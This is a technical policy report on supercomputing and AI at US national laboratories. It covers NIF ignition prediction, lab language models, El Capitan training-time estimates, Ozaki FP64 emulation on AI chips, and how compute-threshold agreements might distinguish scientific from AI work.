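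One of the laboratories' best-documented uses of AI predates El Capitan. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fired its lasers at a target holding a diamond capsule a few millimetres wide, filled with two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion released 3.15 million joules, about 1.5 times the 2.1 million joules of laser energy. This was the first fusion experiment to reach ignition, in the sense of releasing more energy than the lasers delivered. NIF supports stockpile stewardship by creating some of the conditions found inside a nuclear weapon.

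A Livermore team had estimated the chance of success in advance. Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, describe the method, which Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, had presented earlier. In outline, it has four steps:

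1. Run many simulations of the implosion with different inputs, including flaws such as an uneven capsule.
2. Train an emulator on the results.
3. Compare the emulator's predictions with measurements from earlier shots to find out which flaws are likely, and how much they vary from one shot to the next.
4. Apply that range of flaws to the new design and count the share of cases that ignite.

The emulator makes step 3 practical, because finding all the flaws that fit the measurements can require far more trials than a full simulation code could run. The procedure also resembles QMU, with the uncertainty coming from earlier shots.

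Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the published probability of ignition as 74%. The abstract of an Imperial College London talk, *Predicting fusion ignition*, puts the forecast made a week before the shot at around 50%, much higher than for any earlier design. The lower figure is the better guide to what the team knew before the shot, since researchers can refine a model after seeing the result. A single shot can't show which number was closer to the truth, because ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance was 74% as if it was 50%. The stronger evidence for the method is that it rated this design well above earlier ones, and this design achieved ignition.

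### Language models inside the laboratories

The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC), the successor to ASCI, pays for El Capitan and has also planned for AI. Staff from the weapons laboratories contributed to NNSA's *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024), and members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, commented on it. Sandia had a chatbot by May 2024, and Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat* (2025) describes Sandia as the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give employees access to a separate copy of a large language model. They could use it for sensitive questions but not classified ones.

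Commercial models have a weakness for this work, because their developers never saw the laboratories' internal data. The laboratories can't simply pool those data either. Their answer was Chandler, a prototype language model that they announced in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). They trained it by federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and only the weights travel. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data for a while. Software then averages the three sets of weights,

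new weight = (Sandia's weight + Los Alamos's weight + Livermore's weight) / 3

and sends the result back to all three for the next round. The simple average treats the laboratories equally, although a developer can also give more influence to the one with the most data.

Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* calls Chandler a pilot project. Simon Hammond of NNSA says in the article that the agency is "going to need" a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. His comment is about a future need and doesn't show that Chandler was trained on classified data. The researchers also want to ensure that the model can't memorise and repeat its training data. The training software, Meta's Torchtitan, already works on El Capitan, where Sandia and Livermore staff showed that it scales well.

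Federated learning makes a compute threshold harder to enforce. If three laboratories each did 4 × 10^23 operations on a shared model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^24, but no laboratory would exceed a per-site limit of 10^24. Inspectors would have to find out that the three jobs were training the same model. Traffic between the sites could be a clue, though a weak one if the laboratories exchanged weights only occasionally.

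Los Alamos went further in using a commercial model. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. In May, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. At the end of August, LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025) confirmed that o3 was running there on a classified network.

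Researchers from all three laboratories can use it. Los Alamos says work on Venado includes research on plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats, and NNSA mentions analysing measurements and planning experiments. Gary Grider, who runs the supercomputers at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Other benefits are still only hoped for. Mike Lang, head of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle or weapon parts that are cheaper to make.

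Los Alamos reports only inference with OpenAI's models. A model can answer questions about a classified document without any change to its weights, so an agreement that limited only training would not affect this use. Vox writes that data from the old nuclear tests are now "training data" for AI, which goes further than the documented arrangement with OpenAI.

Vox also puts Venado's speed at 10 × 10^18 operations per second, almost six times El Capitan's HPL speed, yet ranks Venado 22nd in the world in the same article. Venado's GPUs are from the same Nvidia generation as the H200 and together could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Vox's figure probably counts 8-bit operations at the doubled rate the GPUs can reach on matrices with many zeros. By that measure, El Capitan would reach about 180 × 10^18 operations per second.

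Like El Capitan, Venado ran open science projects before it moved to a classified network. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease and electricity grids. The move cut off some open projects, according to Vox, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more machines, Mission for weapons and Vision for open science. In both cases, an exemption for open research would have covered the computer at first, but it switched to weapons work within about a year, as its owners had always intended.

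### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That would take growth of about 7% a year, though there is no agreed unit for measuring scientific productivity.

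Vox puts the Genesis Mission's initial budget at $320 million. By July 2026 the programme had reached $5 billion, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). Horwath reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, on subjects that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first year's awards ended in October with a total of 297 projects. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) names national security as one of the programme's three fields, alongside energy and basic science.

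Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to the programme. The awards and the companies' commitments are on record, but most of the projects are only months old, and doubling productivity is still a target.

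Scientists normally spend the credits on a company's computers, so a science exemption limited to government laboratories would exclude this work. An exemption for any computer that scientists use could include commercial data centres used mostly for AI products.

### How long El Capitan would need for a large training run

The time for a training run depends on the total number of operations and the speed that the machine can sustain:

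time = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak used)

With 46,080 chips, each running at 35% of AMD's BF16 figure of 980.6 × 10^12 operations per second, El Capitan would perform 15.8 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take 17.6 hours and 10^26 would take 73 days. With Lockwood's count of 45,056 chips, the times are 18 hours and 75 days.

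A share of 35% is normal for a well-run training job on many machines, but it may be too high here. If all of El Capitan's original chips took part, even its HPL-MxP score of 16.7 × 10^18 was only 38% of their 16-bit peak, compared with about 80% for Frontier. LLNL's figure for El Capitan's 16-bit peak, 18.2 × 10^18, is also only about 40% of the total implied by AMD's data sheet. The chips may be unable to sustain AMD's figure when the whole machine is running.

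Training runs on Frontier provide another way to make the estimate. The weather network STORM trained at about 53% of Frontier's HPL-MxP speed, and the language model with a trillion weights trained at the equivalent of 40%. The table applies these percentages to El Capitan and adds Tuolumne for comparison.

| Machine and assumption | Speed, 10^18 operations per second | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
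|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 35% of AMD's peak | 15.8 | 18 hours | 73 days |
| El Capitan, same share of HPL-MxP as STORM | 8.8 | 32 hours | 4.3 months |
| El Capitan, same share of HPL-MxP as the language model | 6.7 | 42 hours | 5.7 months |
| Tuolumne, 35% of AMD's peak | 1.6 | 7 days | 2 years |

By the usual rule of thumb, 10^26 operations would train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. At the 14 bytes per weight that Dash and colleagues needed, such a model would fill the memory of about 110 MI300A chips, so the machine could train hundreds of copies in parallel. Communication would be harder than memory to manage, because each chip can exchange data with other nodes at 25 billion bytes per second, about a two-hundredth of the speed at which it reads its own memory. As on Frontier, the developers would have to keep most of the traffic within each node, here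 a group of four chips.

They would also need trillions of words of text, on a network with no connection to the internet, and people who know how to keep a training run of this size stable. Before the main run, they would normally train many smaller models to choose the design and settings. Afterwards, they would need to train the model further to turn it from a text predictor into a useful assistant. With tens of thousands of chips, some would fail during a run lasting months, so the program would have to save its state often and restart from the last saved copy.

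The laboratory's own rules also limit the size of a run. According to LLNL's *El Capitan*, no job may run for more than 24 hours, and one that uses more than 4,150 of the 11,520 nodes needs special permission. At 35% utilization, the largest ordinary job could do about 5 × 10^23 operations in a day. A run of 10^26 operations on the whole machine would need at least 73 consecutive jobs, each with special permission. The laboratory could change these rules at any time, but the run would still block all weapons simulation on the machine, the laboratory's main substitute for nuclear testing, for months. A run of 10^24 operations would occupy the machine for only a day or two.

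El Capitan is small compared with the largest commercial AI clusters. Its peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 46,000 H100 chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024. By 2026 the largest clusters were on the order of a million H100-equivalents, some 20 times El Capitan's size. At 35% utilization, a million H100s could do 10^26 operations in a little over three days.

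As long as companies can use such clusters freely, exempting El Capitan would add little to the world's capacity to train AI. The exemption would matter much more under a strict agreement that shut the large clusters down or kept every training run below 10^24 operations. El Capitan would then be one of the most powerful AI computers still running, at a site especially hard for inspectors to enter.

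## 2024 to 2026: AI chips lose double precision and software rebuilds it

Until 2024, each new generation of Nvidia's high-end computing GPUs was faster than the last in both FP64 and the AI formats. Blackwell was the first generation in this line to be slower in FP64 than the one before, as Luszczek, Gadepally and colleagues note in *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation*.

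The table gives peak speeds for multiplying dense matrices, in trillions of operations per second. The figures for B200, B300 and Rubin come from Uchino and colleagues. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the MI355X. The rest are the manufacturers' own ratings. The last column is each chip's fastest 8-bit speed divided by its FP64 speed.

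| Chip | FP64 | FP8 | INT8 | 8-bit speed / FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 19.5 | none | 624 | 32 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 30 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 37 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 122 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.2 | 4,500 | 150 | 3,750 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 17,500 | 250 | 530 |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 122.6 | 1,961 | 1,961 | 16 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 78.6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 64 |

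The B300 is about 31 times slower in FP64 than the B200. Some sources give its speed as 1.3 trillion operations per second, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Rubin recovers most of the loss, but its 33 trillion operations per second only roughly match the H200's ordinary FP64 circuits, and the H200 also has faster FP64 matrix units. AMD has also reduced FP64 speed. The MI355X is slower in FP64 than the MI300A in El Capitan, and the MI455X, AMD's 2026 chip for AI, performs just 5 trillion FP64 operations per second.

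Chipmakers have cut back on FP64 because its multipliers take up a lot of silicon, and the companies that buy most of these chips train and run neural networks, which don't need it. Nvidia's B300 has the same basic architecture as the B200, but its matrix units are rebalanced in favour of a 4-bit format for AI. Speed in that format rose from 9,000 to 14,000 trillion operations per second, while FP64 and INT8 each lost about 97% of their speed. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) explains that INT8 lost speed because it works well for inference but poorly for training, whereas FP8 can do both.

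Nvidia offers scientists software in place of the missing circuits. Its specifications for Rubin list 200 trillion operations per second of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication, six times the native speed. The software uses a method named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, who proposed it with colleagues in 2012.

### Ozaki-I: cutting numbers into slices

The first version of the method resembles BF16x9, the technique that builds FP32 products out of BF16 ones. The main difference is that Ozaki-I first turns the inputs into whole numbers, so that the matrix units can multiply and add them without any rounding. To multiply two matrices, A and B, the software takes four steps:

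1. Find the largest entry in each row of A and each column of B, and scale the whole row or column by a power of two, so that every entry becomes a whole number with a fixed number of bits.
2. Cut each whole number into s slices of about 8 bits. The leading slices of all the entries in A form one matrix, the second slices form another, and so on, and the same for B.
3. Multiply the slice matrices on the INT8 matrix units, which add up the results in 32-bit integers.
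4. Shift each product to its proper place, add the products together and undo the scaling.

A decimal example with two-digit slices shows the arithmetic for a single pair of entries. To multiply 271,828 by 314,159, cut the first number into 27, 18 and 28, and the second into 31, 41 and 59. The products fall into groups according to their place value:

| Place value | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|
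| 100,000,000 | 27 × 31 | 837 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 × 41 + 18 × 31 | 1,665 |
| 10,000 | 27 × 59 + 18 × 41 + 28 × 31 | 3,199 |
| 100 | 18 × 59 + 28 × 41 | 2,210 |
| 1 | 28 × 59 | 1,652 |

All nine products together give the exact answer, 85,397,212,652. The first six give 85,396,990,000, which is within three parts in a million. Ozaki-I therefore skips the products of low-order slices, so s slices require s(s + 1)/2 full matrix multiplications instead of s².

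FP64 numbers have 53 significant bits, counting the leading 1. If every 8-bit slice stores its own sign, each has seven bits left for digits, so the software needs eight slices and 36 multiplications. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Anders and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia stores the sign only once, which reduces this to seven slices and 28 multiplications.

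### Ozaki-II: working with remainders

In *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), Ozaki, Yuki Uchino and Toshiyuki Imamura replaced the slices with remainders. The idea is to divide each whole number by several different divisors, called moduli, and calculate only with what is left over. The moduli must have no common factors. Here is the multiplication 23 × 34 with the moduli 7, 11 and 13:

| | Remainder for 7 | Remainder for 11 | Remainder for 13 |
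|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 34 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Product of the remainders | 12 | 1 | 80 |
| Remainder of that product | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that only one whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 leaves the remainders 5, 1 and 2. To find it, the computer uses three constants that it can prepare in advance. The first, 715, leaves a remainder of 1 for 7 and 0 for the other two moduli. The constants 364 and 924 do the same for 11 and 13. Then

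5 × 715 + 1 × 364 + 2 × 924 = 5,787

and dividing 5,787 by 1,001 leaves 782, which is 23 × 34. Sums work in the same way as products, so the method extends to whole matrices.

Ozaki-II needs fewer multiplications because each remainder is multiplied only by the other number's remainder for the same modulus, whereas a slice must be multiplied by most of the other number's slices. Each modulus therefore requires one matrix multiplication. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, so the moduli multiplied together must exceed that range. Uchino and colleagues choose moduli no larger than 256, such as 256, 255, 253 and 251, so that the remainders fit in INT8. They calculate that FP64 requires at least 14 moduli.

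Uchino and colleagues report that, in practice, 15 moduli match the accuracy of seven slices. Including one extra multiplication to choose a safe scaling, the moduli method takes 16 multiplications, compared with 28 for the slices. The advantage grows with precision, because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of slices but only in proportion to the number of moduli. *Ozaki Scheme II* reports that in a test well beyond double precision, 22 moduli were about as accurate as ten slices, which take 55 multiplications.

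Calculating the remainders and reconstructing the answer also takes time. For small matrices this overhead outweighs the savings, and Ozaki-I is often faster.

### From INT8 to FP8

Both versions suited the B200, which is as fast in INT8 as in FP8. The B300 and Rubin have so little INT8 capacity that the software had to move to FP8. But FP8 can hold consecutive whole numbers only from −16 to 16, and remainders that small would limit the moduli to 32 and below. Even all eleven suitable moduli in that range would together cover fewer than 48 bits, too few even for FP32.

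Uchino and colleagues solved this by storing each remainder as two FP8 numbers. For example, 200 = 16 × 13 − 8, and 100 = 16 × 7 − 12. Multiplying two such pairs would normally take four products, but a trick known as the Karatsuba method does it in three:

- first parts: 13 × 7 = 91
- second parts: (−8) × (−12) = 96
- sums of the parts: (13 − 8) × (7 − 12) = −25

The missing middle term is −25 − 91 − 96 = −212, and the answer is 256 × 91 + 16 × (−212) + 96 = 20,000. The larger remainders also allow larger moduli, so 12 moduli are enough for FP64. The FP8 version takes 37 matrix multiplications, three for each modulus and one for the scaling. That is more than twice as many as with INT8, but the B300 is 30 times as fast in FP8 as in INT8. Slicing would be much less efficient in FP8. For matrices of ordinary size, Mukunoki needed 11 slices and 121 multiplications, with every pair included.

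### Choosing the number of slices

The shared scale in the first step is the weak point of both versions. Suppose a row of A contains 271,828 and 3.14159, and the matching column of B contains 1 and 100,000. The true result is 271,828 + 314,159 = 585,987. With six digits and one scale for the row, the software stores 3.14159 as 3 and gets 571,828, an error of 2.4%. FP64 hardware avoids this because each number has its own exponent.

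Extra slices can fix the error, and Nvidia's software estimates how many it needs before multiplying. In simplified form, Schwarz and colleagues calculate

extra digits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among the products

In the example, all three exponents are 5 in powers of ten, so the calculation gives 5 extra digits. Going from six digits to eleven raises the number of two-digit slices from three to six and the number of multiplications from six to 21. The real calculation uses powers of two and takes the worst case over the whole matrix, so a few entries that need many extra digits can slow the entire multiplication.

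The software also searches the inputs for infinities and for the code that marks an invalid result, because the slices can't represent them. If it finds any, or if emulation would need too many slices to be worthwhile, it uses the chip's native FP64 circuits. Schwarz and colleagues ran a test that other researchers had designed to detect fixed-width arithmetic. Emulation failed without the safeguards once the range of the inputs was wide enough, but with them its errors were comparable to those of native FP64. The checks took less than 10% of the running time.

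The software still differs from FP64 hardware in small ways. For example, it treats negative zero as ordinary zero and doesn't always produce an infinity where the hardware would. The fallback also needs native FP64, which is a more serious problem for the newest chips. A chip like the B300 would process a difficult matrix at the speed of the few FP64 circuits Nvidia left in place.

### Measured speed and accuracy

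Świrydowicz and colleagues, all at AMD, measured Ozaki-II on three chips using open-source software from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The GB300 they tested combines a B300-generation GPU with an Nvidia CPU. The table shows speeds for square matrices, in 10^12 FP64 operations per second, with 16 moduli for INT8 and 12 for FP8.

| Chip | Rows and columns | Native FP64 | Emulated with INT8 | Emulated with FP8 |
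|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | not tested |
| MI355X | 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 | not tested |
| B200 | 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| B200 | 32,768 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 66.8 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| GB300 | 32,768 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74.2 |

For large matrices on the GB300, emulation runs 67 times as fast as the chip's own FP64 circuits and slightly faster than the H100's native peak. For small matrices on the other two chips, emulation is several times slower than native FP64. Nvidia's own software, which uses Ozaki-I, gains less on chips with strong native FP64. Schwarz and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.3 times on the GB200 and 13.2 times on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card with very little native FP64.

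HPL should benefit from emulation more than almost any other program, since it spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's version can use emulation, with 15 moduli by default. NVIDIA warns users to expect low native HPL speeds on the B300. Emulated runs can't improve a machine's TOP500 ranking. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a theoretical study of emulation on Rubin, estimates that emulation would make HPL about six to eight times as fast on each GPU.

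Luszczek and colleagues tested the accuracy of an HPL-type calculation on a Hopper GPU, the generation before Blackwell. They built a system of 256 equations whose matrix entries take on a wide range of values during the solution. With six slices the scaled error was 39, above HPL's limit of 16. With seven it was 0.32, and it took nine to match native FP64, at about 0.0002. They could also construct matrices that failed with seven slices, but seven were enough for the random matrices HPL uses, which are much easier.

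NVIDIA tested two materials codes that use real scientific data. One of them, BerkeleyGW, calculates how electrons in a material move between energy levels. Emulation sped up its main matrix multiplications and kept the results within the accepted tolerance of one part in 10^10. The automatic safeguards used more than 55 bits, but a fixed 55 bits was faster and still met the tolerance.

Quantum Espresso, a widely used density functional code, ran 1.5 times as fast with the automatic setting on an RTX Pro 6000. With 39 bits it ran almost three times as fast and its output still agreed to 12 significant digits, so at least in this benchmark the program didn't need all 53 bits of FP64 in its matrix multiplications. Schwarz and colleagues measured a much larger speedup of 13.2 times for matrix multiplication alone on the same card, partly because a complete program does other work as well.

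There is less evidence on energy. Schwarz and colleagues cite earlier work in which INT8 emulation did more operations per watt than native FP64. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to compare the two on H100, GH200 and B200 chips and find out how the range of the inputs affects speed.

### Is FP8 enough for science?

In June 2026 Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN computing centre in Kobe that houses the Fugaku supercomputer, argued in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that science could largely do without native FP64. He first rejected the usual defence of chips like the B300, that most scientific programs are memory-bound and would leave extra FP64 circuits idle.

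The B300 can read 8 trillion bytes per second but do only 1.3 trillion FP64 operations per second. A program that does more than 0.16 operations per byte, or 1.3 per FP64 number, is therefore compute-bound. Even a simple heat-flow calculation, which updates each point on a grid from its six neighbours, does about 0.5 operations per byte. For that calculation, the B300's memory could supply data for 4 trillion operations per second, three times what its FP64 circuits can handle.

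Matsuoka proposes to make up the difference with FP8. Dividing the chips' FP8 speeds by the 37 multiplications that Ozaki-II requires gives a ceiling of about 135 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second on the B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin. Memory would then again limit most programs. Matsuoka argues more broadly that scientific programs consist of a few recurring types of calculation, including dense and sparse matrices, regular grids and Fourier transforms. Programs built from these types can run on FP8 if programmers can express each type as matrix multiplication and Ozaki-II can turn those multiplications into FP8 operations.

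The first versions of the paper did not account for the work of converting every input into remainders, which other circuits must do before the FP8 units can start. When a program multiplies two n-by-n matrices, it uses each entry in n multiplications, so the conversion is worthwhile. But when it multiplies a sparse matrix by a single vector, as many simulations do at every step, it uses each matrix entry only once. Three Nvidia engineers pointed this out, and Matsuoka's September revision assigns such calculations to the native FP64 circuits, at least until someone reduces the work of conversion.

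Matsuoka also concedes that the method falls short for three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which are common in simulations of turbulence and materials. On a grid with 1,024 points along each edge, a transform would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on the B300, although the memory could deliver the data in 12.9 milliseconds. The revised claim, much narrower than the title, is that FP8 could do most of the multiplication in programs dominated by matrices, with support from other circuits.

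The speeds come from a mathematical model, which AMD's measurements partly check. The 74 trillion operations per second on the GB300 are 55% of Matsuoka's ceiling for that chip, close to the revised paper's estimate that large dense matrices on Rubin will reach about half of that chip's ceiling.

Świrydowicz and colleagues object that most scientific computing isn't matrix multiplication. They profiled eleven programs on AMD chips, including codes for neutron transport, fluid flow and molecular dynamics, and found that matrix multiplication dominated only one. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. The evidence for this figure is weak because the sample consists of benchmarks and simplified codes, including HPL, and has no density functional program like Quantum Espresso. AMD also has a commercial interest in the question because it is preparing the MI430X,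 a chip with fast native FP64.

Their calculation of what happens on newer chips is more persuasive. They measured 131 parts of these programs and compared each with the ratio of FP64 speed to memory speed on future hardware. About 50 parts would become compute-bound on Rubin, and roughly 100 on AMD's own MI455X. Matsuoka and the AMD team therefore agree that too little FP64 will slow down programs that used to be memory-bound, but they disagree about how many of those programs emulation can help.

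Data from the Perlmutter supercomputer give an idea of how common such programs are. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) analysed 75,703 jobs that ran on its A100 GPUs in March 2025. They classified 81% as memory-bound. In 44% of the jobs, the ordinary FP64 circuits were the only arithmetic circuits used significantly, and another 18% used both these circuits and tensor cores.

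The 81% figure suggests that faster matrix multiplication alone would do little for most of these jobs. It isn't evidence that they would run well without native FP64. They were memory-bound by the standards of the A100, which has far more FP64 speed per byte of memory traffic than the B300, so many could become compute-bound on a B300. The study also counts every job equally, and 85% of jobs used a single node, so the memory-bound share of total computing time could be quite different.

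Memory capacity is another constraint. Two matrices with 40,960 rows and columns each, plus their product, take up about 37.5 gigabytes in FP64. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that Ozaki-II with 16 moduli needed another 83 gigabytes for the remainders, and the B200 ran out of memory. The FP8 version needs even more. Lockwood notes that many scientific programs are already short of memory. Programmers can reduce the requirement by processing the matrices in blocks, and Matsuoka's design would keep the remainders inside the chip, but RIKEN's software doesn't yet include such a feature.

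Ozaki-II can also still produce errors when its inputs span a wide range. The AMD team multiplied the columns of one random matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time, but Ozaki-II with a fixed number of moduli became less accurate as the range grew, and its results were visibly wrong once the powers ran from about 2^-34 to 2^34. Nvidia's safeguards for Ozaki-I are meant to catch such cases, but Uchino and colleagues say that choosing the moduli automatically for Ozaki-II is still future work.

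In the November paper, condition numbers of up to 10^17 did not affect how closely the emulated matrix products matched native ones. This contradicts the earlier view of AMD's Nicholas Malaya, a co-author of the paper, who TechBriefly (2026) reported in January expected emulation to break down on ill-conditioned problems, those that greatly magnify small errors. The native products differed slightly across the three chips, but the emulated ones were identical to the last bit, which is useful to scientists who need to reproduce a result on another machine.

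On this evidence, FP8 is enough for programs that spend most of their time multiplying large dense matrices, provided the software checks the range of the inputs, but it isn't yet enough for the sparse and irregular calculations that many other simulations rely on. Nvidia gave Rubin about 27 times the native FP64 throughput of the B300, which fits this conclusion, and some laboratories still insist on chips with more.

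### Number formats as a test for science

An agreement could not reliably exempt scientific chips by the formats they support. Every chip in the first table is fast in at least one AI format, so a chip with good FP64 performance may also be useful for AI. Emulation can also make chips with poor FP64 performance usable for science. A GB300 has hardly any FP64 circuits, but with emulation it can multiply large matrices to double precision about twice as fast as a B200 can with its native circuits.

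The 2006 export formula counts only 64-bit operations. Under it, the B300 would score 0.36 weighted teraflops, compared with 20 for the older H200, although the B300 is more than twice as fast in FP8. If regulators counted the emulated 64-bit speed that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured, the B300's score would rise to 22.

A rule could instead be based on the number format in use. Heavy use of native FP64 is still a fair sign of simulation, because neural networks have little need for it. But a materials code running through Ozaki-II makes heavy use of the FP8 or INT8 matrix units, as a language model does. Like BF16x9, Ozaki-II also inflates the operation count, by a factor of 37 in its FP8 version.

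The laboratory also cannot always say in advance how many INT8 multiplications a program will need, because Nvidia's software chooses the number of slices after examining the data. The same program might need 28 for one pair of matrices and 45 for another pair of the same size. Bayraktar says that once a user turns on emulation in the library, other libraries that depend on it use emulation too. An honest scientist could therefore have trouble explaining a machine's INT8 activity. A company training a language model in FP8 could claim that the work was emulated double precision, and the number format alone would not disprove the claim.

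## 2025 to 2026: new machines follow the AI market or leave it

AI companies buy far more chips than scientific laboratories do, so the laboratories have limited influence over what Nvidia and AMD make. Since 2025, some have responded by buying chips designed for AI, others by ordering a version with strong FP64 performance, and a Chinese centre by building the world's top-ranked machine without accelerators.

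| Machine | Site | Main processors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X GPUs | running |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | announced in October 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos, for weapons | Nvidia Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | delivery due in stages to September 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos, for open science | Nvidia Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | announced in October 2025 |
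| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X GPUs | planned for 2028 |
| FugakuNEXT | RIKEN, Kobe | Fujitsu CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | planned for about 2030 |
| LineShine | Shenzhen | LX2 CPUs | running |

### Buying the AI market's chips

Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes it as the first of two machines that AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with the Energy Department. *TOP500新增28套超算*, from the Chinese investor portal 东方财富网, gives its HPL speed as 221 × 10^15 operations per second. Each of its MI355X accelerators can do at most 78.6 × 10^12 FP64 operations per second, so Lux must have at least 2,800 of them, enough for at least 14 × 10^18 FP8 operations per second. Lux therefore has 12% of El Capitan's HPL speed but at least 15% of its FP8 capacity.

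Argonne's Solstice is to have 100,000 GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which includes both the B200 and the B300. The choice between them hardly matters for AI, since either chip would give Solstice an FP8 peak of about 450 × 10^18 operations per second, five times El Capitan's. It matters a great deal for traditional simulation, because Solstice's FP64 peak would be 3.7 × 10^18 with B200s but only 0.12 × 10^18 with B300s, about half of Lux's HPL score. Emulation could make up for only part of the difference.

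### Why Los Alamos chose three kinds of hardware

Mission will replace Crossroads, a CPU-only machine that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses for weapons simulation. The laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes Mission's three partitions. Ranger has only CPUs and is meant for the most complicated three-dimensional simulations. Sandstone has four GPUs in each node and is meant for simpler simulations and for training AI models with more than 500 billion weights. Starlight connects 72 GPUs in a rack and is meant mainly for running advanced AI models.

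Los Alamos says it designed Mission around the bottlenecks in its own programs, such as "memory-bound sparse accesses and branching found in complex multi-physics codes". Branching means a program runs different calculations in different parts of a simulation. A GPU typically processes cells in groups of 32 or 64. If some cells in a group contain metal and others gas, the GPU has to run both calculations for the whole group and discard the results that don't apply. A CPU core can run only the calculation each cell needs. Sparse access means fetching numbers from scattered places in memory. Memory delivers data in blocks, so a program that needs one 8-byte number from a 64-byte block wastes seven-eighths of the traffic.

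The laboratory expects a Ranger node to be more than three times as fast as a Crossroads node, with little change to programs beyond recompiling. For simulations of a single kind of physics, it expects Sandstone to be 13 times as fast as Crossroads. Both figures are forecasts, but by June 2026 staff had tested a Vera chip and found its memory speed on track. The gap between the two figures suggests how much speed a laboratory gives up by keeping its most complicated codes on CPUs. Moving them to GPUs can take years, as it did for the SCREAM climate model.

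Los Alamos also gives an economic reason. It pays for features that only its own programs need, while "leveraging the massive base of investment in cloud and AI" for everything else. Faster memory is one benefit this can bring. Chatbots need it, so Nvidia gave Rubin a memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, about four times that of El Capitan's MI300A. The memory-bound climate code that Bertagna and colleagues measured on Summit could therefore run up to four times as fast on a Rubin as on an MI300A, even though Rubin's FP64 circuits are only about half as fast as the MI300A's ordinary FP64 circuits.

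Los Alamos scheduled Starlight, the AI part of Mission, for delivery in November 2026, ten months before Ranger and Sandstone, and plans to move Mission to classified work in March 2028. The GPUs in one Starlight rack have about 20 trillion bytes of memory. That is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights during training, which would take 14 trillion bytes at the 14 bytes per weight that Dash and colleagues needed on Frontier.

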